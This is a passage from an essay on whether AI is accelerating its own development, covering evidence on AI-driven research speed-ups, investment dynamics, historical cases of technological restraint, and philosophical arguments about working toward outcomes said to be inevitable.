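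The research group Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it tried six recent AI systems on its own work. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The systems tended to recycle existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. If choosing good research questions resists automation, it could be the 10 days of human work that limit the whole project.

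Companies have nevertheless handed over a rapidly growing share of the work. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development that AI did largely on its own, with only broad human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These figures don't measure how much faster the work goes, since a company could hand over the easiest quarter of its work and gain little speed.

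### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The strongest evidence of faster progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks at the company, a small METR team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its systems about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks.

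The public version of this finding rests on an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's score on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included AI systems from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their systems more closely to the tests.

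METR guessed that AI's own work accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by the time of the study, though it thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the explanation. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

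In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used one indicator in the private version to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

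If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that they would need to be about 10 times as productive. AI improves through better software and more training compute, so if training compute grows no faster than before, software must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally to software research, researchers must become 4 to 9 times as productive to achieve that with the same experiments. Cotra's estimate is higher because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

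Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12, which fits. But Kwa estimated a gain of about 2.5 for a few months earlier, counting only help with coding. AI may have improved very quickly over the summer, and it may help a lot with other parts of research. If not, something besides AI's own work must explain more of the doubling than METR thinks.

One possible cause of faster AI progress is a change in how companies train AI. In late 2024 they began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found that progress sped up on three of them at about that time, while the fourth showed no acceleration. Two straight lines fitted those three best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier systems. A new training method can produce this kind of acceleration even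 if people do all the research.

That change came too early to explain a speed-up that began in October 2025, though companies could have made a similar advance since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public systems alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased systems rule this out, because their scores keep rising at the faster rate. Those scores are evidence that progress stayed faster for about a year, but self-acceleration would require the rate to rise again as the new systems take over more of the research.

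### How to tell AI's work from more money and chips

We can't use time horizons to separate these causes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They derive a model in which the two must grow in proportion, so slower growth in computing power would slow the growth of time horizons. The model assumes that a software intelligence explosion can't happen, so it can't be evidence against one. But it does show that growth in computing power could account for the whole trend in time horizons up to 2025.

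Companies could separate the effect of better software from that of extra chips by measuring how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed test score. Suppose a company trains a system this year that matches last year's best score with a quarter of the computing power. Its software has become four times as efficient, however many chips it has bought. If that yearly gain then rose from fourfold to eightfold, software progress would have sped up.

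This would still leave open whether AI, people or a larger budget for experiments had produced the gain. A company could find out with a trial like METR's, in which it randomly assigned some research teams its newest AI system and the others last year's, and gave them all the same number of chips for experiments. If the teams with the newer system found twice as many useful improvements, the difference would be due to the AI. Repeating the trial with each new system would show whether AI's contribution was growing faster than the problems were getting harder, which is what the software loop requires.

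Such a trial would be expensive, and teams that share code would also share the benefits of the better system. As an easier step, Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how they divide research spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Economists could combine those figures with measurements of software efficiency to estimate r much more accurately.

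### The investment loop

Money and chips also form a loop. An AI company sells access to its systems, spends the revenue on chips and uses them to build better systems that bring in more revenue. This resembles Land's loop between commerce and industry more closely than the software loop does, because each cycle needs customers and investors.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this apparent self-acceleration comes from adding together companies that grow at different rates. Todd says OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold.

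Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold:

| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | – |
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1-fold |
| 2 | 123 | 100 | 223 | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | 429 | 1,000 | 1,429 | 6.4-fold |

The combined total's growth rate is rising, although neither company's own growth rate is. The combined rate can't rise above tenfold, and it would fall if the faster-growing company slowed as it ran out of new customers.

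The loop also has to draw on the rest of the economy. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year and says that a large acceleration in chip production would require dramatic economic changes. Spending can double easily when it is a tiny part of the economy, but each further doubling now has to take electricity, construction workers and savings away from other uses.

Most of this spending comes before the revenue meant to justify it, so it depends on investors' expectations, which weakened in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, the day METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI and whether it would be profitable. An index of chipmakers'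 shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*.

Existing chips keep running when share prices fall, and large technology companies had already committed to years of further spending. Money was also still available. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public two weeks after the fall. But The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* reports that Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. Such companies must draw down savings, borrow or sell shares. If lenders and shareholders lose confidence, raising money costs more, the companies order fewer chips, and slower AI progress gives investors another reason to doubt.

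The software loop could continue for a while without new investment, because better software gets more work out of existing chips. A long fall in investment would therefore help show how strong that loop is. If chip purchases levelled off and AI still improved faster each year, growth in the number of chips could no longer be the reason.

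## Can societies choose which technologies are built, and when?

The software and investment loops in AI run only while companies keep building AI and governments let them. Societies have often delayed technologies and sometimes changed the order in which they arrived. But it is hard to find a technology that the whole world gave up even though it offered a large, quick advantage over rivals. History therefore only partly supports some writers' view that technology follows a fixed path and that companies and governments could not halt AI development for long.

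### The case for a fixed path

To prove that technology's path is inevitable, someone would have to rerun history and see whether the same inventions appeared in roughly the same order. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, set this standard in *Progression of the Inevitable* and accepted that nobody could meet it. Defenders of the idea therefore look for cases where something like a second run took place.

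The strongest recent case comes from Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize, who begin with inventions that more than one person made independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, unaware of each other's work, both worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in a molten mineral and passing an electric current through the mixture. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephones on the same day.

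Barnett and colleagues also compare civilisations that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, its people had been out of contact with the Old World for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs, like the Spanish, irrigated their fields, laid out streets in a grid, traded with currency and paid taxes to a monarch's officials. The researchers infer that a society's problems often have only one efficient solution.

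Barnett and colleagues' remaining evidence is a series of failed bans. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press, Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, and the United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s, all without lasting success. People did restrain nuclear power and human cloning, but Barnett and colleagues think these were easy to restrain because coal and gas can replace nuclear power and cloning would take decades to benefit anyone. They accept that people can delay or regulate even a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", but not that people can forgo it.

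They think full automation is such a technology. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean faster, but someone still has to be in every room. A company with a thousand robots that work alone can clean a thousand rooms at once without any human cleaners. For the same reason, they expect machines that replace workers to beat tools that assist workers in almost every job.

Mechanize sells automation, so its founders gain if engineers and investors believe this. Their critic Drago has the opposite interest because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to work on behalf of individual people.

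### When several people invent the same thing

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, though nobody can know in advance what it will be. The sociologist Robert Merton later collected 261 examples and noticed that scholars had been independently rediscovering this pattern since the early nineteenth century.

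A list of independent discoveries can't show how common they are. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, gathers studies that tried to count them. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a project's whole life. Of the protein structures that biologists worked out between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% had more than one team working on them independently. For American patents, only about 0.02% of cases involved a dispute over who was first to invent something.

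Famous inventions are very different. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person described a workable version or seriously tried to build one. In 72 of those cases, more than one person succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

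The two results are consistent if important problems attract more people, which raises the chance that someone else will publish the same idea. In Clancy's example, if that chance is 2% each year, there is about a 67% chance that nobody else publishes the idea within 20 years. If it is 10% each year, the figure falls to about 12%. He concludes that the main trunk of knowledge would survive the loss of almost any discoverer, but many of its branches would not. The most vulnerable ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

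A multiple also indicates how long the world would have waited for the next inventor. If Hall had become a lawyer, Héroult would still have found the process in 1886. Other gaps are much longer. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, when nobody had the materials to make one, and Bell Labs filed its own in 1948. In another essay, which the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes, Potter writes that the ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them.

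Barnett and colleagues say that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. For example, they estimate that the computing power needed for GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI, became available in about 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. But people chose to supply those prerequisites. Drago points out that Google published the design such models depend on when it could have kept it secret, and that OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return. Different decisions could have delayed the prerequisites as well as the model.

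Bell and Gray lived in the same country, knew the same science and hoped to sell to the same customers. Their near tie in inventing the telephone shows that neither man was indispensable, but not that a society with other laws and interests would have had telephones in the 1870s. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. Governments, companies and universities influence what investigators work on whenever they decide what to fund.

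When wars have cut researchers off from each other, their work has diverged. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The two sides' research topics drifted further apart with each year of fighting. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up whole fields that Americans barely touched. One American, Persi Diaconis, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned around 1990 that Soviet colleagues had done a great deal of work on it. Yet the two superpowers had many of the same major technologies, including jets, satellites and hydrogen bombs, partly because they watched and spied on each other.

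### Societies that never met

Civilisations that had no contact with each other are a better test than inventors who read the same journals. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations developed. Drago replies that the peoples of ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never on carts, although the Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than 60 miles long.

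Historians often explain the absence of wheeled transport among the Aztecs and Incas by the lack of large animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push barrows themselves, and that the Incas had llamas. The llamas lived thousands of kilometres from the Aztecs, but his point about barrows is stronger than he makes it, because Europeans used carts for thousands of years before they took up the wheelbarrow in the Middle Ages. People can therefore have every part of a useful invention and still not make it for a very long time.

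The order of inventions also varied. The Incas governed millions of people without writing, keeping their accounts on knotted cords, while the first states in Mesopotamia developed writing early on. Timing varied even more, as the gap between the Americas and Australia in Kremer's comparison shows. Some convergence is real, since people invented farming separately in several parts of the world, but it covers a few basic technologies over thousands of years.

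Barnett and colleagues support their case with an analogy from biology. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved very similar eyes, each with a lens, an iris and a retina, although their common ancestor had no such eye. Insects, however, have done well with compound eyes made of hundreds or thousands of tiny lenses, so evolution often produces the same solution more than once but also produces different ones.

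Drago therefore refutes the claim that every society will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order. His argument is less effective against the weaker claim that a society's different path may last only until a more powerful rival arrives. The Aztecs' path lasted until the Spanish came with steel, horses and ocean-going ships, conquered Mexico, and then introduced carts.

### How competition selects technologies

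Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argues that people can make every decision about technology and still have little control over the result. He developed the argument as an academic in the early 2010s and restated it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Critics of technological determinism had said that technology only opens a door and compels nobody to walk through it. Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

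Each group is free to adopt a new technology or refuse it. If the technology is useful enough, at least one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger. That group can then take customers, land or allies from those that refused, and they have to adopt the technology too or become poorer or weaker. Eventually the technology is everywhere, even if most people would have preferred a world without it.

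Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century. They brought gunmaking under central control, let it shrink and kept most foreigners out. Japanese smiths went on making old-fashioned matchlocks, so Dafoe exaggerates when he says that Japan lost the technology. But Japan's guns fell far behind Europe's, and for two centuries the country came to no serious harm as a result. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon that Japan could not match, and demanded that it open to trade. Within 15 years the shoguns had lost power, and the new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

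The sea had given Japan time, as Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out. A country on the plains of Central Asia could not have ignored its neighbours' weapons for so long. How much time a society has also depends on the size of the advantage it refuses. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and the one that refuses a technology grows by 2% a year. This table shows how long the adopter would need to become twice as large:

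| Adopter's growth rate | Time until its economy is twice as large |
|---|---|
| 2.1% | about 700 years |
| 5% | about 24 years |
| 30% | about 3 years |

In the first case a society could refuse the technology for centuries, but in the last it would have less time than many parliaments need to pass a major law.

Dafoe's mechanism is therefore strongest when a technology soon brings a large advantage, rivals can reach the people who refuse it, and at least one rival is free to adopt it. An agreement that rivals can enforce removes the last condition, so Land's account of capitalism's escape depends on a failure to coordinate. Dafoe also thinks military competition has weakened in the modern era, though fear of falling behind an adversary still influences governments.

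Governments seldom wait to lose a war before building a new weapon. Political leaders imagine losing and build the weapon beforehand, just as an aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of planes. But they can imagine wrongly. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that physicists might soon make extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. The letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Fear of a German bomb was enough to prompt the project, even though, according to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), Germany never mounted a sustained effort to build one.

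In the same article, Dafoe complains that politicians and engineers talk about AI as a force from outside society, while most scholars think that people shape technology. He traces part of this disagreement to method. Historians who study one laboratory see arguments, dead ends and choices but rarely a war, while those who study a thousand years see many wars and the disappearance of the societies that lost them. Both groups can be right about what they study, so a society may have real choices for decades that competition later overturns.

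### Bans, substitutes and a moving target

Dafoe's conditions help explain the failed bans in the Mechanize essay. British law did not apply to American mills, and American encryption rules could not stop programmers abroad from copying software at no cost. In both cases one government tried to keep an existing technology from spreading, so the failures are poor evidence about whether many governments could agree not to develop a new one. The printing press is an odder example, because Barnett and colleagues judge the censors by the growth of Protestantism, but Spain and Italy, where censorship was severe, stayed Catholic.

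They regard nuclear weapons as the true test, because nothing else can replace them. The result so far is mixed. Nobody prevented the invention of the bomb, and no treaty has abolished it. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more have the industry to build them. South Africa built six bombs and had dismantled them by the early 1990s. Under a 1968 treaty, inspectors check civilian nuclear sites, and many countries without bombs rely on an ally that has them.

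Drago's best point is that if restraint is easy when a good substitute exists, people can make restraint easier by creating one. For decades solar and wind power cost far more than coal. Governments subsidised them, largely because of climate change, and manufacturers cut costs as they produced more. Both now compete with fossil fuels on price in much of the world. Without the subsidies they might well have become cheap eventually, but much later, so people did influence the timing and order of energy technologies.

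Dafoe is less optimistic that people can often do this. He told 80,000 Hours that scholars probably exaggerate how far early choices fix later ones, because some technologies were always going to work better. To steer technology successfully, someone has to find two workable paths, foresee where both lead and pick one that others aren't already taking. Clean energy met these conditions unusually well, since scientists had warned for decades about burning coal. The conditions are harder to meet for Drago's own proposal, AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, because the same system can often do both.

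Drago also accuses Barnett and colleagues of changing their claim. They first say that technologies in general appear soon after they become possible, but later say this only of technologies that bring a decisive advantage. If people then judge which technologies bring a decisive advantage by looking at what societies built, no example can count against the theory.

The objection is sound, but a more careful determinist could answer it. Engineers could estimate a technology's advantage before anyone knows whether it will spread, and set a date by which it should have spread. Barnett and colleagues set no such date for full automation. They say only that one generation is too short to judge the case of human cloning.

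### A destination without a timetable

Bostrom (2009) states the determinist view more carefully in *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research and development "effectively cease". It concerns capabilities rather than particular devices. Carts, railways and lorries all provide the capability to move heavy goods overland, so the Aztecs' lack of carts doesn't refute the conjecture.

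Bostrom's reason is that neglected technologies become easier to develop as instruments and general knowledge improve. A project that once needed a national programme may later need only a tiny effort. Dafoe sees this pattern in AI, where important ideas had to wait until computing power was cheap, and then any doctoral student could try them. If Bostrom is right, restraint becomes harder the longer it lasts, because a ban that once had to cover ten large laboratories may later have to cover thousands of small ones.

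He accepts that the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people try. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, for example because of permanent restraint, even though other research continues.

Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't determine when technologies are invented or in what order. Bostrom remarks that it can be easy to say where a traveller will be after five hours even when it is hard to say where she will be after one. The order also matters because the conjecture applies only if research continues. If a dangerous technology destroys civilisation before anyone develops a defence against it, research ends and the remaining capabilities are never developed.

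In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller also believes that technology largely determines what societies are like, but rejects Mechanize's conclusion. Keller draws an analogy to water, which runs downhill, though much of it sits in lakes and glaciers and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. Keller also argues that independence was bound to come for the countries that left the British Empire, but Canada's was slow and peaceful, while India's displaced millions of people and led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. When and how a change happens can matter as much to the people living through it as whether it happens.

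### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, and Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, have each collected cases in which people held a technology back. Maas thinks such cases are easy to overlook because a technology that nobody built leaves few traces. Their collections are biased in the opposite direction from the lists of multiple inventions, which contain only things that somebody eventually made. Neither kind of list can show how often restraint succeeds, but individual cases can show when it succeeds.

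| Technology | Restraint | Outcome | Large, quick advantage over rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Dozens of countries banned it after 1997 | No confirmed case | No |
| Biological weapons | The US gave them up in 1969, and a treaty took effect in 1975 | The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale | Doubtful |
| Nuclear power | Austria rejected it in 1978, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 | Its share of world electricity fell from about 17% in the 1990s to 9% | Usually modest |
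| Supersonic passenger flight | The US banned it over land in 1973 | Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003 | No |

Human cloning probably became feasible some time after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Nobody has cloned a human, but Barnett and colleagues are right that this is weak evidence about whether societies can hold back technologies with quick benefits. A country that cloned its best physicists would have to wait at least 25 years for them to grow up, and the clones might choose other careers. Public revulsion and the high failure rate of animal cloning could also explain why it hasn't been done.

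Biological weapons looked more useful to some governments than to others. President Nixon ended the American programme partly because disease acts slowly and unpredictably, and because the United States already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. President Yeltsin admitted this in 1992. The treaty has no inspectors, so it is weak evidence that an agreement can stop a government that wants a weapon. Yet the United States kept to its decision through two decades of Soviet cheating without military disaster, which suggests that these weapons offered too little advantage for a country to lose out by refusing them, as Dafoe's mechanism would require.

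Nuclear power shows that individual countries can refuse a useful technology with little economic harm. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, but voters rejected nuclear power by about one percentage point and the plant never opened. Austria had plenty of hydroelectric power and stayed rich. France made the opposite choice and gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors. In the United States, reactors still produce nearly a fifth of the electricity, though Barnett and colleagues mention the view that people nearly ended nuclear power there. American utilities almost stopped building new reactors, and high costs and regulation both contributed.

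Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, half the usual time, but it burned far more fuel per passenger and its sonic boom disturbed people on the ground. Only 14 entered airline service. The American ban on civil supersonic flight over land ruled out many routes, though high costs might have kept the market small anyway. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, so it may have only delayed overland supersonic travel, by about half a century.

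Dafoe's mechanism favours technologies that help one group get ahead of another, whether or not they do the most good. In one of Grace's examples, American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s. The bacterium kills about half a million people a year, so a vaccine could have done enormous good. But a country without one would not have lost a war or its export markets, so competition put little pressure on the regulators.

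AI that can replace most workers would probably offer a large, quick advantage over rivals, as nuclear weapons did and cloning did not. The successful cases of restraint therefore don't show that governments could prevent such AI from being built, nor do the failed bans show that they couldn't, because single governments imposed most of those bans on technologies that already existed.

### Withdrawing an AI system that already exists

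Governments have begun to restrict advanced AI systems, but the clearest case so far concerns who may use them. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode and also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

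The withdrawal shows that a government can act on AI quickly, using powers it already has. Customers use such models through the developer's service, so one order to one company can cut off nearly every customer. The encryption rules of the 1990s failed partly because anyone could keep and copy the software. An order to withdraw a model would be similarly ineffective if the developer had already published it for download.

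But the order restricted access to models that Anthropic had already built, so the company could restore them 19 days later. Withdrawing a model doesn't erase the knowledge of how to make it, and the interruption was much shorter than a large training run. To find out whether governments can hold back development, researchers would need a case in which a government restricted training, or the chips it requires, for long enough to affect when the next generation of models appeared.

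## If an outcome is inevitable, why would anyone work for it?

Barnett and colleagues call full automation inevitable, yet they ask engineers to help bring it about. Holding both positions creates a dilemma. If technology will accelerate no matter what people do, urging them to accelerate it seems pointless. If urging them does make a difference, the process depends on their decisions, and they might decide otherwise. Stoic philosophers, Marxists and accelerationists have all tried to resolve this dilemma, and their answers depend on what they mean by "inevitable".

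### The patient and the doctor

The earliest full version of this problem that survives is in *De Fato*, a work on fate that the Roman statesman Cicero wrote in 44 BC. It supposes that you are ill and that fate has already settled whether you will recover. If you are going to recover, you will do so whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are not, a doctor won't save you, so there is no point in calling one. Philosophers named this the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

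The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument. He allowed that some events might be fated regardless of what anyone does, such as the day of Socrates's death. But other events depend on something else happening. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, he must also be fated to sleep with a woman. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must also be fated to have an opponent. In the same way, you may be fated both to call a doctor and to recover as a result.

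The mistake is in the words "whether or not". Suppose a patient with pneumonia will start antibiotics tomorrow and recover. It is true today that she will recover, but it doesn't follow that she would recover without the antibiotics. Even if she learned today that she would recover, she would have no reason to throw the pills away.

Carneades, who led the rival school of sceptics, thought this reply conceded too much. If earlier causes settle everything, they also settle whether the patient calls the doctor, and then nothing is in her power. Chrysippus compared a person to a cylinder. A cylinder needs a push to start moving, but it rolls because of its shape, and people likewise respond to events according to their character. Philosophers still disagree about whether that is enough for freedom. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) holds that a later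 critic, Alexander, found a version of the Idle Argument that does count against the Stoics.

People who want to speed up or slow down technology need to know only whether the outcome would be different without their effort, so they don't have to settle the question of free will. Chrysippus showed that an outcome can be settled in advance and still depend on effort, but he didn't show that every settled outcome does.

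### Marx's birth pangs

Marx and Engels wrote in the *Communist Manifesto* that the victory of the working class was inevitable and then spent decades organising workers to achieve it. In 1995 the socialist writer John Molyneux asked why anyone would need to fight for socialism if Marx had proved it was inevitable.

In his 1867 preface to *Capital*, Marx wrote that a society can't leap over the stages of its development or abolish them by law, but it can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". A pregnancy will end whether or not a midwife is there, but a good midwife may shorten the labour and save the mother's life. On this view, political effort is worthwhile because it affects when the change comes and how much people suffer on the way.

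The philosopher G. A. Cohen came to think the comparison had done harm. In his Gifford lecture *Hegel in Marx*, he called it the "obstetric motif" in the Marxist idea of revolution. A midwife delivers the baby but doesn't have to design it. According to the Mises Review, a libertarian journal, Cohen thought this way of seeing politics had left socialists unprepared for what to do after a revolution. Marx also expected the working class to become the immense majority, but more advanced machinery eventually shrank it. People who are sure that something is coming may therefore neglect to work out what it should look like, and they may be wrong that it is coming.

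### The worker who went to sleep

The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov argued in his 1898 essay on the role of the individual in history that it makes sense to work for an inevitable revolution because human action is among its causes. He was answering critics of Marxism, who joked that forming a party to bring about an inevitable revolution was like forming one to bring about an eclipse of the moon. Plekhanov agreed that a party to promote an eclipse would belong in an asylum, because human action isn't among the causes of an eclipse.

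He made the point with simple algebra. Suppose an event will happen once a set of conditions, S, is complete, and someone has correctly predicted when that will be. A supporter hears the prediction and goes to sleep until then. But the prediction counted his own work, a, as part of S, so when the day arrives the conditions amount only to S − a. The event still happens on time if someone else has seen him asleep and taken over his work. Otherwise it may come later, in a weaker form, or not at all.

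Plekhanov thought even the most powerful people were replaceable in this way. If a bullet had killed Napoleon early in his career, France would still have wanted a strong general to restore order, and another would have come forward. The replacement might have fought fewer wars, and many events would have been different, but Plekhanov believed the French Revolution would have had the same final result.

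Plekhanov could not test this, since nobody could remove Napoleon and run the period again. His algebra also means that an outcome cannot be certain if it depends on any one person's effort. It is certain only if someone would always replace the sleeping worker, which makes that worker's effort unnecessary.

### When everyone has a reason to act

Cohen had earlier tried to explain how an outcome could be certain even though it depends entirely on people's choices. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), he wrote that for Marx, revolution is inevitable "because of what men, being rational, are bound, predictably, to do". Left Voice, a Trotskyist publication, calls this fatalism. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) defends Cohen's argument by comparing it to supply and demand. Economists can correctly predict that people will buy less of something when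 its price rises, even if not every buyer is perfectly rational.

In Cohen's account, an inevitable outcome is certain only because people will act on the reasons they have, so "fatalism" is the wrong word for the idea. When a theatre catches fire and the exits are open, the audience will certainly leave, because everyone wants to live. Nobody would conclude that they could stay in their seats and end up outside anyway.

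But each person who leaves a burning theatre saves her own life, whereas someone who stays at home during a successful revolution gets the benefits anyway, without risking prison or death. Economists call this free riding.

As a smaller example, suppose a factory has 1,000 workers, and a strike will succeed if at least 600 join. Success would bring every worker a rise worth £1,000, including those who stayed at work, but each striker would lose £200 in wages. A worker who thinks there is a 1% chance that the result depends on her would gain £10 on average from joining, and lose £200. If all the workers reason this way, the strike fails, although each would have been £800 better off if everyone had joined.

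Believing that victory is inevitable makes this worse. A worker who is certain that 600 others will strike knows that her absence will make no difference. If enough workers share her certainty and stay home, fewer than 600 turn up. So an outcome that is inevitable in Cohen's sense can stop being inevitable when people hear that it is.

Real strikes do succeed, partly because unions give strike pay and workers remember who let them down. People also join because they think a cause is just, a motive Cohen later emphasised. But they need organisation to act on these motives. In *Rationality and Class Struggle*, Levine and Wright (1980) criticised Cohen for moving too quickly from what a class has an interest in doing to what it is able to do. According to *Analytical Marxism*, Cohen also came to doubt whether Marx's theory of history was defensible.

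His argument works better for technology than for revolution. A company that builds a better AI system can sell it, so it doesn't need to care about progress in general, and neither does the innovator in Marx's example of competing firms. If enough companies have such reasons to innovate, technology will advance because they predictably act on them.

Free riding then becomes a problem for other people. An enthusiast who wants faster progress for everyone's sake can leave the work to companies that do it for money. A government that wants the world to go slowly would often gain most if every other country held back while its own did not. This makes restraint harder to organise than acceleration. It doesn't make acceleration inevitable, because an agreement with penalties changes which choice is rational, as it did for the two cities and the cannon.

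### Popper's objection to historical prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper denied that anyone could know the course of history in the first place. He used "historicism" for the belief that social science can discover where history is heading, and attacked it in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His central argument has three steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
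2. Nobody can predict scientifically what people will know in the future. To predict a discovery in full, someone would already have to make it.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history scientifically.

Popper's argument is a strong objection to detailed forecasts of technology. A person in 1800 who could have described exactly how a transistor works would have invented it. But broad forecasts don't need such detail. Engineers in the 1970s correctly expected chips to become much denser without knowing every method that would make this possible. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is broader still, since it names no devices or dates, so Popper's argument barely affects it.

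Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A law of physics holds everywhere, but a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that support it, and he accused historicists of forgetting to ask what those conditions were. Someone who treated the long acceleration of world population as a law, for example, would have had no reason to expect it to end. Any self-acceleration in AI would also depend on conditions, including the supply of chips and the returns to research.

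### Anti-praxis

The unconditional accelerationists of about 2017 avoided Marx's problem by giving up on organised political effort. They called their position anti-praxis, "praxis" being the Marxist word for action guided by theory. Edmund Berger explained it in March 2017 in Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis*. The only action he rejected was collective attempts to steer the process, by left or right, which he thought would become impossible in the long run.

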